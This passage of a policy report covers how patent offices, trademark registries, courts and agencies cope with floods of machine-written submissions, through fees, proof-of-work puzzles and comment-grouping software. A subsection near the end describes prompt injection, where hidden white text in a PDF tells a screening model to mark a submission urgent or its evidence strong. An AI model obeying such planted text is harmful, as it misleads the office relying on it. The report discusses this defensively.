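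The campaign also targets agencies that file for clients. In June 2025 CNIPA announced action against 35 agencies with large numbers of abnormal applications and said it planned to suspend businesses and revoke licences, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA June 2025 Press Conference* (2025). National Law Review also reports that one agency CNIPA later penalised had filed applications in the name of a patent attorney who neither drafted nor reviewed them.

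China's subsidies for granted patents ended in 2025. Grants of invention patents, the main type, fell by 29% in the first half of that year, according to Schwegman's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025*. Over the whole year they fell by only 7%, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026), so grants in the second half must have been about 17% higher than a year earlier. That swing probably reflects the pace of examination more than a change in what people filed.

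Grants of utility models, a simpler kind of patent, fell by 27% in 2025. China's patent office, CNIPA, had also begun examining those applications more closely, so the end of the subsidies doesn't explain the whole drop. But ending a subsidy removes the reason for worthless filings without requiring officials to identify them. It is most likely to hurt inventors who relied on the money to pay their fees.

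China has a similar problem with trademarks. From January 2027, a new law will require CNIPA to reject applications that are filed without intent to use the mark and clearly exceed normal business needs, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi. Malicious applications that cause harm can bring fines of up to 100,000 yuan. CNIPA will also be able to cancel marks unused for three years without waiting for a complaint.

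### Fabricated evidence of use in the United States

The United States already tries to keep unused names off its trademark register. Most applicants must send a specimen, such as a photograph of labelled goods, to show that they sell something under the mark. Applicants can fake a specimen with image-editing software by pasting a name onto a picture of someone else's product, and AI image generators make this easier.

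Fake specimens were part of the case against Seller Growth, the foreign firm behind the 52,000 filings that the USPTO terminated in August 2025. The office permanently barred the firm from filing trademark documents for itself or anyone else, according to Buchanan's *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications and Registrations*.

In January 2026 the office accused another firm, Shenzhen Huanyee, of making more than 19,000 submissions without the right qualifications and giving false information in thousands of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026). USPTO's *Fighting fraud* reports that the office issued 11 orders in six months, aimed at about 10,500 filings. Several of the orders concerned firms that had impersonated the office or invented registration requirements.

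That is about 950 filings per order, so pursuing filing firms takes far less work than judging each photograph separately. But it can also punish clients who had real products and paid the firm in good faith, because they lose their registrations along with everyone else. Letting them submit genuine evidence at a reduced fee would be fairer, though they might still lose their place to someone who applied in the meantime.

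The USPTO has terminated more than 3,800 patent applications for rule violations since October 2024, including more than 400 in April 2026 that involved unauthorised representatives, according to a USPTO notice. In the notice, the office advises applicants to check that their representative is registered with it.

### AI in the filing figures

The clearest sign of AI is in Australian provisional patent applications. A provisional application costs about A$100, secures a filing date and gives the applicant 12 months to decide whether to make a full application. The US figures below come from testimony by USPTO director Squires (2026), and the Japanese figures come from the JPO's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026). The others come from IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026), Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show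 Impact of AI and Continued Decline* (2026) and Saiganak's *EPO Technology Dashboard 2025 Released*.

| Type of patent application | Number in 2025 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, provisional | 6,867 | +58% |
| New Zealand, provisional | 745 | +79% |
| Australia, standard | 30,327 | −0.4% |
| Japan | 358,313 | +16.8% |
| United States (fiscal year) | about 475,233 | +2% |
| European Patent Office | more than 200,000 | +1.4% |

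In Australia, 52% of provisional patent applicants filed without an attorney in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. The share who had never filed before reached 63%, compared with around 42% in the previous four years. IP Australia says this pattern is consistent with AI making drafting and searching cheaper. Mark Summerfield, who writes the Patentology blog, can think of no other plausible explanation. Attorneys filed almost as many provisional applications as before, so AI seems to have brought in new applicants rather than taking clients from attorneys.

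Some of the new filers were prolific. Nuwey, a company registered on 12 December 2025, filed 158 provisional patent applications before the end of the year, all naming the same inventor. At A$100 each, they would have cost A$15,800. Most other new filers sent only one or two, so a higher fee or a cap would affect them very differently from Nuwey.

Self-represented applicants in Australia filed 2,563 provisional patent applications in the first ten months of 2025, up from 993 a year earlier, according to Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025). The increase has added little work for examiners so far, because they do not examine provisionals in substance. Summerfield found in 2017 that more than 90% of self-filed provisionals led to nothing further. If a tenth of the 1,570 additional provisionals became full applications, examiners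 would have about 157 more to examine, or 0.5% of a year's total.

Applicants who paid attorneys in the past may have been more committed than those who used a chatbot one evening, but a polished draft could also encourage more of the new filers to continue. Summerfield worries that these filers will not understand examiners' objections and will have a chatbot reply. They may also discover that the draft left out essential details, which they cannot add without losing the original filing date.

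Almost all of Japan's growth in patent applications in 2025 came in December, when the JPO received 82,188, about 51,600 more than a year earlier. Applications then returned to normal, with 77,718 in the first three months of 2026 compared with 77,497 a year before, according to a later edition of the JPO's statistics. Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) calls the December surge unusual.

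SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, may well have filed many of the December applications. Its published applications in Japan rose from 252 in 2023 to 10,600 in 2025, and had reached 18,315 for 2026 by August, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi. From August to October 2025, it also ran a contest for students' ideas produced with generative AI, under rules that let SoftBank apply for patents on the entries. The timing fits, but offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so most of the December applicants may not be named until mid-2027.

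The surge had not reached Japanese examiners by the end of 2025, because they examine an application only if someone requests it and pays a separate fee, roughly ten times the filing fee. The request must generally come within three years. Requests fell slightly in 2025, to 226,686. By March 2026, applicants had requested examination of about 78% of the applications filed in 2022, according to the JPO (2026). At the same rate, the extra applications from December would produce about 40,000 additional requests, but the second fee gives applicants a good reason to drop the weak ones first.

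The American and European totals show no comparable surge. According to the USPTO (2026), its backlog of unexamined applications fell from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 that September, and by April 2026 it was issuing first decisions faster than new applications arrived. But Summerfield points out that other countries release little information about unpublished applications, so a rise in American provisional applications like Australia's could go unnoticed.

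The number of newly published inventions in generative AI doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, according to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*. Those figures count inventions by subject, regardless of how the applications were written, and attorneys may have drafted many of them in the usual way.

### Rules on AI-written applications and prior art

Patent offices have mostly made rules about who is responsible for an application and who counts as an inventor, instead of banning AI-written text. The USPTO's November 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool and accepts only humans as inventors. The EPO's guidelines hold applicants responsible for what they file, whether or not they used AI. Neither approach requires a detector, but one person could still file 158 applications under either.

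China's definition of abnormal applications goes further and also covers inventions that a computer has mostly generated at random. An applicant who uses a chatbot to describe a real invention should not fall under that rule, though an examiner reading the application may find the two cases hard to tell apart.

The USPTO has also tried to help applicants judge their own chances. According to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), it began a pilot in October 2025 in which software searched the prior art and sent applicants up to ten documents before examination, so that they could amend or abandon a weak application. The office granted only 76 of 169 requests to take part, and the pilot has since closed, probably for lack of interest, according to Osha Bergman Watanabe & Burton's *AI Use at the USPTO*. Seventy-six applications are too few to affect the office's workload.

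Machine-generated prior art could burden examiners even if the number of applications didn't grow. Someone could use software to publish a million technical descriptions online, any of which might count against a later patent. A description generally defeats a claim to the same invention only if a skilled reader could make the invention from it, so an examiner who finds one has to judge whether that is possible. If this added an hour to each of the 475,233 applications the USPTO received in fiscal 2025, the office would need about 300 more examiners, assuming each works 1,600 hours a year.

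Fees and caps cannot prevent a flood of machine-written descriptions in the prior art, because nobody submits them to the patent office. Ignoring these documents would save time, but it would let people patent things that were already public, and examiners would first have to establish whether a person or a machine wrote each document. None of the companies and experts consulted for the Japan Patent Office's *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), a study of how to protect AI inventions, wanted to exclude material from the prior art just because AI had generated it.

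## Proof-of-work

Proof-of-work requires the filer's device to solve a puzzle before the office accepts a submission. This takes computing time instead of the money that patent offices charge applicants. The filer doesn't need a bank card and, as with a flat fee, doesn't have to prove who they are.

Two IBM researchers, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, proposed the idea in 1992, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993) proposes that senders do a calculation that might take ten seconds to solve but a hundredth of a second to check. Solving 1,000 of these must take about 1,000 times as long as solving one. A tedious form fails this condition once a heavy filer automates it.

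### How the puzzle works

Many current versions resemble Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed in 1997 and set out fully in *Hashcash* (2002). It relies on a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a fixed-length string of zeros and ones (bits) that looks random. Changing one letter of the text changes the string unpredictably, so the only practical way to get a particular pattern is trial and error. An office could use it like this:

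1. The office's server sends the filer's device a random challenge and a difficulty, k.
2. The device adds a trial number to the challenge and computes the hash. If the hash does not start with k zero bits, it tries another number.
3. The device sends the number that worked, and the server checks it by computing one hash.

Each try has a 1 in 2^k chance of success, so the device needs 2^k tries on average, as Cook (2018), in *What is proof-of-work?*, explains. The average wait is:

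seconds = 2^k ÷ hashes per second

A difficulty of 24 requires about 16.8 million hashes. In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy measured a free cloud machine at about 2.1 million hashes a second. The other two speeds in the table are assumed round numbers, because devices vary widely.

| Device | Hashes per second | Average wait at k = 24 | One person in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
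| Old phone (assumed) | 210,000 | 80 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Free cloud machine (measured) | 2.1 million | 8 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Graphics card (assumed) | 2.1 billion | 0.008 seconds | 0.024 seconds |

The last column reflects luck. The chance that a device is still searching after m times the average wait is about e^(−m), or 5% when m is 3. Back describes other researchers' suggestion to reduce this variation by setting several small puzzles instead of one large one. Sixteen puzzles at k = 20 take the same total work on average as one at k = 24, but the total time varies a quarter as much.

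The server has to keep a list of used solutions so that nobody can submit one twice. It should also issue the challenges itself. Back warns that an attacker who can choose the challenges could spend a year preparing solutions and use them all on the same day.

### What a ten-second puzzle costs

If each puzzle takes ten seconds, a heavy filer in the office example needs about 33 minutes of machine time a month to send 200 submissions. The machine can do this unattended, while staff need 100 hours to read the submissions.

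The electricity costs almost nothing. A computer that draws 120 watts uses a third of a watt-hour in ten seconds. At 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, an American price from 2004, that is about 0.003 cents per submission, or just over half a cent for all 200. *Onions Got Puzzled* (Lee, Kim and Kang, 2025) used a cloud rental price of just under 10 cents an hour for its tests. At that price, renting a machine would cost about 0.027 cents per submission and 5 cents for the month.

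Writing the text probably costs more than solving the puzzle. If a language model costs $10 per million tokens (word fragments) and a page takes 700 tokens, generating the page costs 0.7 cents. Renting a machine to solve the puzzle adds only 4% to that, or 0.4% for a ten-page submission.

### Why it did not stop spam

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton worked out how hard an email puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. They estimated that a machine cost about $1 a day to run and that a spammer would want to earn another $1 a day from it. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message and could afford to do so again. At that price, a machine would bring in the required $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day, so a puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to keep it below that number.

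Many spammers, however, used other people's computers, which they had infected with viruses. If they controlled a million of these, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, by requiring a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve for each message.

Both limits are well above the 60 or so legitimate emails that the average computer sent each day, but some people send far more, often in a short time after switching on their computer. Using records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the 43-second puzzle would delay about 5% of users in a busy hour, and the 346-second puzzle 13%. Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable for email, according to an article on CircleID, a website about internet policy.

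Most genuine filers send a public office one submission a month rather than 60 messages a day, so they could tolerate a much harder puzzle. But a submission can be worth far more to its sender than a tenth of a cent. Broadband for America spent enough on each fake net neutrality comment to rent a cloud machine for about five hours, so a puzzle would have had to take that long to double the campaign's costs.

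### Varying the puzzle by sender

One reply to Laurie and Clayton, Debin Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), proposed an easy puzzle for senders with a good record and a hard one for newcomers and anyone recently caught sending spam. In a simulation where a filter classified 99% of messages correctly, the puzzle took an average of about 349 seconds for a spam message and 52 seconds for a legitimate one.

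The average of 52 seconds is still longer than the 43-second puzzle that would have held up 5% of users in a busy hour, though most senders with a good record would spend less time than the average. The scheme suits public offices even less well, because a person making their only benefit claim has no record and would get the hard puzzle, while a firm that files every week could earn the easy one.

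Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed puzzles only for messages that a filter already suspects. An office could do this with a detector of machine-written text, and a person wrongly flagged would be delayed by a minute but could still file. Adam Back explained in a 2004 email that he was using Hashcash in a similar way, to reduce false positives from spam filters without requiring it of everyone. He added that puzzles could be required only for a sender's first contact. Laurie's *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) replied that such additions might change the calculations but brought many complications, and that proof-of-work "cannot be a complete solution in itself".

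### Tor's puzzle for overloaded sites

The difficulty can also rise and fall with the server's load, as Back suggested. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, introduced this kind of defence for onion services in August 2023, after attackers had been overwhelming some of them with connection requests. Onion services are sites that do not receive their visitors' internet addresses, so they cannot block the addresses that send the most requests.

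The puzzle is normally off until a site comes under strain. The site then publishes a suggested difficulty, visitors' software solves a puzzle automatically, and the site gives priority to the visitors whose software did the most work. Solving a puzzle takes 5 to 30 milliseconds at first, rising to about a minute in a heavy attack (Pavel, 2023, *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services*).

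Lee and colleagues tested the defence by flooding their own onion service for 24 hours. A visitor with an ordinary desktop normally waited about ten seconds to connect. The attack added only a few seconds when the puzzle was on, but when it was off, most attempts took longer than the browser's 90-second limit. This is good evidence that a puzzle can keep a site accessible during an automated burst, at least against an attacker with 30 processor cores, as in this test.

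The system cannot distinguish an attack from a surge of legitimate users. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* gives the example of a news site that publishes a very popular article. The proof-of-work difficulty rises, and some genuine readers cannot connect. A tax office would have the same problem on the last day for filing, and people with slow devices would be the most likely to miss the deadline.

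### Anubis and the AI scrapers

Since 2025 many websites have used a free tool called Anubis against scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before the page opens. Duke University Libraries began introducing it in June 2025, after floods of more than 40 requests a second had stopped a catalogue that normally received about one. Duke says its sites then responded much faster. In a forum discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an operator of the Finnish journal platform Journal.fi reported a 60–70% fall in traffic and no complaints from blocked visitors, though some may have left without complaining.

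The puzzles take too little computation to explain these results. Ormandy points out that the default puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes, which his free cloud machine could compute in a thirtieth of a second. One solution gives access for a week. He estimated that the machine could solve a puzzle for each of 11,508 websites in about six minutes.

Anubis probably works because many scrapers are simple programs that do not run the code in a web page. Its developer, writing for Tigris Data, describes it as a test of whether software that claims to be a browser behaves like one. It becomes less effective once scrapers run the code, and by August 2025 some could solve the puzzles, according to a message by Andy (2025) on a Debian mailing list. Software that operates a real browser, as many AI agents do, can pass without special effort. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports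 that Anubis's documentation recommends puzzles as a supplement to stronger checks, such as recognising a browser by its technical features.

The CIA's onion service has Tor's defence, and Anubis's developer says that the United Nations uses Anubis. But these puzzles limit connections and page requests, not submissions. Under Anubis's default settings, a filer could solve one puzzle on Monday and send 200 forms by Friday. To limit submissions, an office would have to require a new solution for each form and tie that solution to the form's text. Dwork and Naor's design for email did this by including the message, the time and the recipient in the calculation.

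### Slow phones, batteries and assistive technology

Puzzles take longest on the cheapest devices. Tor's FAQ warns that its puzzle runs 10 to 40 times slower on some hardware, so half a second of work can become five seconds or more. It also warns that slow devices may be unable to connect during an attack. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker could cheaply raise the difficulty for everyone. When they did this to their own service, the average wait on two ordinary phones exceeded the 90-second limit.

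Researchers have narrowed the gap between fast and slow machines with puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed. Laurie and Clayton cite a design in which the slowest machine took only four times as long as the fastest. Tor's puzzle also uses memory heavily. An office that adopts proof-of-work should choose this kind of puzzle over a plain hash, which favours anyone with a graphics card.

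Short puzzles hardly drain a phone's battery. If an old phone draws 3 watts while solving a puzzle, an 80-second puzzle uses less than 1% of a 10-watt-hour battery. An hour-long puzzle would use 30%, and the phone might switch off its screen or suspend the browser before finishing.

For people with poor sight, a puzzle that their device solves automatically is easier than an ordinary CAPTCHA. The prototype described in *NGCaptcha* (2025) loses this advantage because it adds an image test after a puzzle of a few seconds. A page that shows progress only as an animation could also leave screen-reader users unsure whether anything is happening. The page should announce the wait in text and let people finish writing while the device solves the puzzle.

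Some people cannot start the puzzle. Duke warns that visitors are more likely to be blocked if they use an older browser or have turned off cookies or JavaScript, the language web pages use to run such puzzles. Anyone still blocked can fill in a contact form, which staff usually answer within five business days. That wait may be acceptable for a library catalogue, but a tenant with three days left to appeal against an eviction would need a telephone number or a paper form. Advice charities that file for hundreds of clients would need an exemption. Dwork and Naor planned for legitimate bulk senders by giving trusted agents a secret shortcut through the calculation.

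### Bursts, patient filers and long texts

A ten-second puzzle limits one machine to 360 submissions an hour, which can stop a careless script from crashing a website. It might have stopped the student who filed more than 7.7 million comments on net neutrality, since one machine would have needed about two and a half years to solve the puzzles, but he could have rented enough machines to finish in days for about $2,050. Broadband for America would have paid about $2,260 to solve the puzzles for its comments, a tiny fraction of its campaign's cost.

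The puzzle would barely delay a filer who spaces out submissions. The people who shared one account at the US trademark office often filed three minutes apart, long enough to solve 18 ten-second puzzles between applications. The example office would still receive close to 7,500 submissions a month, because its heavy filers and the senders using false names would need only about 14 hours of machine time in total to solve their puzzles.

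To limit a filer with one machine to ten submissions a month, each puzzle would have to take that machine three days. A genuine claimant with a similar computer would have to leave it running for three days, and one with a device a tenth as fast would need a month. The heavy filer could rent more machines for about $6.90 per submission, in effect paying a fee that the office never receives.

A puzzle also does not limit the length of a submission, because it takes the same time for one page as for 400. An office could require a separate puzzle for each page, but this would also burden a worker who attaches a year of payslips. At ten seconds a page, the puzzles for one of the 4,000-page letters sent to Germany's social courts would take about 11 hours of computer time. The sender could leave a computer running overnight, and the court would still have to read the letter.

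## Grouping, sorting and reading with software

Puzzles, fees and caps limit how many submissions arrive. An office can instead reduce the minutes each submission takes, the other number in the load formula, without turning anyone away. More governments seem to have chosen this route than added barriers. In the survey by Schmitz and colleagues, governments responded in 56% of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), added friction in 14 (17%) and redesigned the service in 13 (15%), always in small ways. Most of the AI tools handled a single step, such as gauging the sentiment of comments on a local plan or spotting fake medical certificates. The survey did not measure whether any of these responses worked.

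### From form to decision

A full pipeline has six steps:

1. A form asks for each fact that staff need in its own box.
2. Software matches texts that are identical or nearly so.
3. Software groups the remaining texts by the argument they make.
4. Software sorts the queue, so that someone facing eviction on Friday comes before someone disputing a parking fine.
5. Software drafts a summary of each submission or group, with links to the original passages.
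6. A person checks the summary against the originals and decides.

The submission form is the most effective place to limit length, because a chatbot can't submit 4,000 pages through a box capped at 100 words. The FCC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already have separate routes for individuals with short comments and organisations with detailed ones, according to *Implementing Federal-Wide Comment Analysis Tools* (2021), a report by the CDO Council, a group of US federal data officials. In *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, the law firm CMS recommends that bodies facing long AI-written complaints also consider structured formats. It adds that organisations commonly need to answer only the points that matter, not every point in a long letter.

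### Why matching by wording misses reworded text

Copies of a form letter are easy to find because they share most of their wording. A common method cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, three words and compares the two sets:

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ runs found in either text

A 200-word letter has 198 such runs. If a supporter changes one word in the middle, three runs change, so the two versions share 195 of 201 runs and score 0.97. If a chatbot rewrites every sentence, hardly any runs stay the same and the score falls close to zero.

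Comparing every pair of texts is slow, since the 20,000 emails to the South Coast air district would make almost 200 million pairs. A shortcut called MinHash gives every run a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number from each text. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so repeating this with a few hundred different numberings gives a good estimate of it. The software then needs to compare only texts that share some of these numbers. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, used MinHash to group campaign letters in a collection of 42.3 million comments to US agencies.

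Matching of this kind is the duplicate-finding technology that ACUS recommended in 2021, and it still works on campaigns that send a fixed letter.

### Grouping by meaning

To catch rewording, software has to compare what the texts mean. A language model can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

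similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in list a. Scores range from −1 to 1. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but in a two-entry example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

In the CDO Council's example, "We like toast" and "You and I like toast" share only two of their six different words, but their embeddings have a similarity score of 0.92. After tests on comments to two agencies, the council suggested treating pairs that score above 0.85 as very similar.

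Two comments can get a high score and still make different points. "The limit should be 10 milligrams" and "The limit should be 100 milligrams" would probably score close to 1, but an agency would need to answer them differently. Raising the threshold separates more of these pairs but leaves staff with more groups to read.

Grouping by meaning also can't distinguish a reworded campaign from thousands of people who happen to agree. This hardly matters to an agency that has to answer arguments, because one good answer covers both. The agency doesn't need to know whether a chatbot wrote a comment, so it avoids the false accusations that come with AI detectors.

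The council estimated that finding duplicates would save 45 hours per 1,000 comments and sorting by topic would save another 80, or 7.5 minutes per comment in total. It based the estimate on a small time study that was still under way.

### How accurate the tools are

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. For a rule on Head Start, a programme for young children from poor families, a language model tagged passages by topic, sentiment and intent and drafted summaries. Experts then reviewed and refined them, according to HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has built a tool that labels each commenter's position. The tool's inventory entry, HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, lists documentation of its training and evaluation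 data as missing or not available.

British departments have published much more. DSIT's *Consult* describes a tool of the same name, built by the UK government's Incubator for AI. The tool gauges whether each response agrees with a proposal. It also generates a list of topics, or themes, merges duplicates and rewords the topics neutrally. Policy staff approve the list before the software assigns topics to responses. The Department for Transport has a similar tool.

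Evaluators usually score this work with F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the software assigns only A and B, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The Scottish figure in the table comes from *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the benefits figure from *Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025), and the transport figures from *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (Department for Transport, 2025).

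| Test | F1, software against people | Did reviewers start from the software's labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish rules on cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Yes |
| Consult, UK disability benefits | 0.82 | Yes |
| Transport tool, blind test | 0.75 | No |
| Transport tool, live consultations | 0.93 | Yes |

People who start from the software's answer tend to keep it. That probably explains part of the gap between the two transport scores, although the tests used different texts.

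In the benefits evaluation, 125 people checked 87,738 responses. It concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more (0.82) than they agreed with each other (0.71). But the two scores come from different phases, and policy staff gave further feedback on the themes in between. For responses from a campaign website, the evaluation gives both kinds of score from the first phase. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against people, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, Consult scored 0.86 on campaign responses, so the phase makes a large difference. The results support the more modest claim that Consult is about as consistent as a person at sorting responses into themes that people have already approved.

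The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. Reviewers typically took 19 to 23 seconds to check Consult's labels for each response, but most of those responses were only a few dozen words long, and a tribunal claim with evidence attached would take far longer.

### Sorting cases in court

There is much less evidence from courts. More than 60% of US federal judges have used AI at least once in their work, according to a speaker quoted in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). A survey of 135 judges in San Diego County drew only about 15 replies, and several judges who had tried AI tools stopped using them because the information was inaccurate. Florida uses a chatbot to guide people without lawyers through filing in several languages. The National Center for State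 Courts offers a test system where judges can try AI tools without risk to real cases.

Sorting by urgency is safer than sorting by merit, because a wrong guess about merit can bias the judge who reads the case next. If the court asks whether a case is urgent, a chatbot will probably advise everyone to answer yes, so the court should instead ask for a date and a document, such as an eviction notice.

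Even good sorting software misses some urgent submissions. Suppose 130 of 2,600 submissions a month are urgent and the software finds 90% of them. The other 13 people wait in the ordinary queue, and some may lose their homes before anyone reads their papers. To catch these cases, a clerk could look at every submission for one minute, which would take about 43 hours a month.

### The one comment that matters

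The most serious risk is that software will hide an unusual comment that should have changed the decision. Officials told the CDO Council that the comments most likely to change a rule contain evidence, point out a legal flaw or propose an alternative. One engineer may be the only person to make such a point.

Agencies use some of what they read in comments. Spangher and colleagues had a language model compare comments with the passages that agencies later changed or added. By the model's count, final rules used wording from 11% of the comments matched to changed passages and 26% of those matched to new ones. Some of that wording may have come from elsewhere, but the figures suggest that losing a comment can affect the rule.

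Consult was poor at detecting points outside its list of themes. In the Scottish test, it applied the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers applied it 793 times. Some reviewers used the label carelessly, and they later found that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list before the software condensed it. In the benefits test, Consult could not answer "None of the above". Reviewers chose it for 4.5% of responses, or about 3,200 in the second phase. The evaluation treats this as reassuring because no common theme was missing. Checking for missing common themes is reasonable for finding out what most people think, but it is not enough for a US agency, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored one well-supported objection.

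The transport tool searches separately for rare points, labelled "golden insights". It found 90% of those on the final list, but reviewers built that list from the software's suggestions and a random sample of responses that they read. If they read 200 responses out of 15,000, they have a 1.3% chance of seeing any particular one, so they would almost certainly also miss a rare comment that the software had missed.

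A model's confidence does not help an office decide what to check. The Department for Transport found that its model appeared almost certain of every label tested, including the wrong ones. Comparing several models works better. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 comments on a food assistance rule. All four identified support or opposition correctly in 93–96% of a checked sample, but they sorted the arguments very differently. One model averaged 137 themes and another 237, though some of that difference is only in wording. An office could have a person read the comments on which models disagree, but that would not catch everything, because a human reader often described comments in ways that none of the models had.

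Software can also miss evidence in attachments, where experts often put it. Only about 71% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues collected were usable after processing, partly because software could not read some PDFs. An office should therefore have staff read every file that the software can't open, every comment that fits no group, and a random sample of the rest.

### Text written to steer the software

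Senders can also include instructions for the software that reads their submissions. For example, a sender might use white text on a white background in a PDF to instruct a language model to mark the submission as urgent or describe its evidence as strong. Because the model receives the office's instructions and the sender's text together, it may follow the sender's instructions instead of the office's.

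An office can reduce this risk by comparing the text a model receives with the page as a person would see it. It can also limit what the model can do, since a model that can only suggest a label does less damage than one that can close a case.

An operator could also exploit a promise to read every unusual comment by having a chatbot add a strange new argument to each of 500 comments. None of them would fit a group, so a person would have to read them all. A cap per person can limit this if the office can tell people apart, but better grouping can't prevent it.

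### Legal risks

US law requires agencies to consider comments but does not say how they must read them, and agencies interpret this differently. The CDC says in HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling* that the law requires manual review, so its staff still read every comment after the software has sorted them. They can save time only because similar comments are quicker to read together. Contractors used to sort comments by hand, photocopying them, cutting them up and arranging the pieces by category, as the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

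In August 2026, former federal officials warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, explains that agencies must show reasoned decision-making, but nobody can generally trace how current AI systems reach their conclusions. Its examples include the CDC's tool for labelling positions and a Department of Transportation tool for categorising comments.

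The danger probably depends on which step the software performs. If it only groups comments, staff can check the groups, and the agency can explain its decision without mentioning the model. Both would be much harder if the agency let a model decide which objections were significant. The advocacy group Public Citizen says the Trump administration reportedly plans a tool called SweetREX that could analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with human oversight at the agency's discretion.

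Officials could also use software to remove comments they dislike. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of rights groups, told Government Executive that an agency could instruct a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He pointed out that government staff had used ChatGPT in 2025 to pick out humanities grants connected with diversity programmes. A hostile official could have done the same by hand, but more slowly. Publishing the instructions given to the model and recording how it labelled each comment would make such filtering easier to expose.

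Schmitz and colleagues note that laws often prevent governments from automating decisions in individual cases. A person therefore usually has to make the final decision, but may approve whatever the software suggests without reading the file. Saxena reports that in March 2026 a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for a similar lapse, signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied.

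### Who gains from forms and grouping

Structured forms help people who write badly by showing them which facts matter, such as the date a tenant reported mould. Software that groups submissions by meaning may also help them, because it can put a misspelled comment in the same group as a law firm's letter on the same point.

The British evaluations found little sign that the software works less well for some groups. Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on responses from those who did not. The transport tool was not significantly less accurate for people who spoke English as an additional language. But that test used volunteers from an online research site, and only seven respondents had no formal qualifications, so it provides little evidence about the people most likely to struggle with a form.

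People whose problems don't fit the form's boxes are the most likely to lose out. A benefits form may ask for a claimant's hours and wages but have no place to explain that the employer pays by covering their rent. The form needs an open box for anything else, and a person should read the answers. Staff should add a new box when the same kind of answer keeps appearing. People who can't use an online form still need a paper or telephone route, with staff entering the answers for them.

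A model asked to judge merit could also favour some groups' arguments. When Spangher and colleagues had language models write their own comments on proposed rules, most models agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. The test didn't cover how models sort comments, but an office should check for the same bias before using a model to rank arguments.

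### The example office at 23 minutes

Software alone could not rescue the example office. To read all 7,500 submissions in 1,000 hours, staff would have to spend eight minutes on each instead of 30. With the identity check and the cap of five a month, 2,600 remain, and 23 minutes for each is just short enough:

2,600 × 23 ÷ 60 ≈ 997 hours

The office might find those seven minutes as follows. The figures are invented, but the total is close to the CDO Council's estimate of 7.5 minutes per comment.

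| Change | Minutes per submission |
|---|---|
| A form puts dates, names and the request in fixed places | −4 |
| One person handles similar submissions together | −2 |
| Software drafts a summary with links to the evidence | −3 |
| Staff check the summary and the sorting | +2 |
| Total | −7 |

All 2,500 genuine filers would then get a reading and a human decision, as long as those who fail the identity check have another way through. If the office offers those filers the 15-minute video calls described earlier, the calls take about 66 hours a month, and the office has to cut its reading time to about 21.5 minutes per filing.

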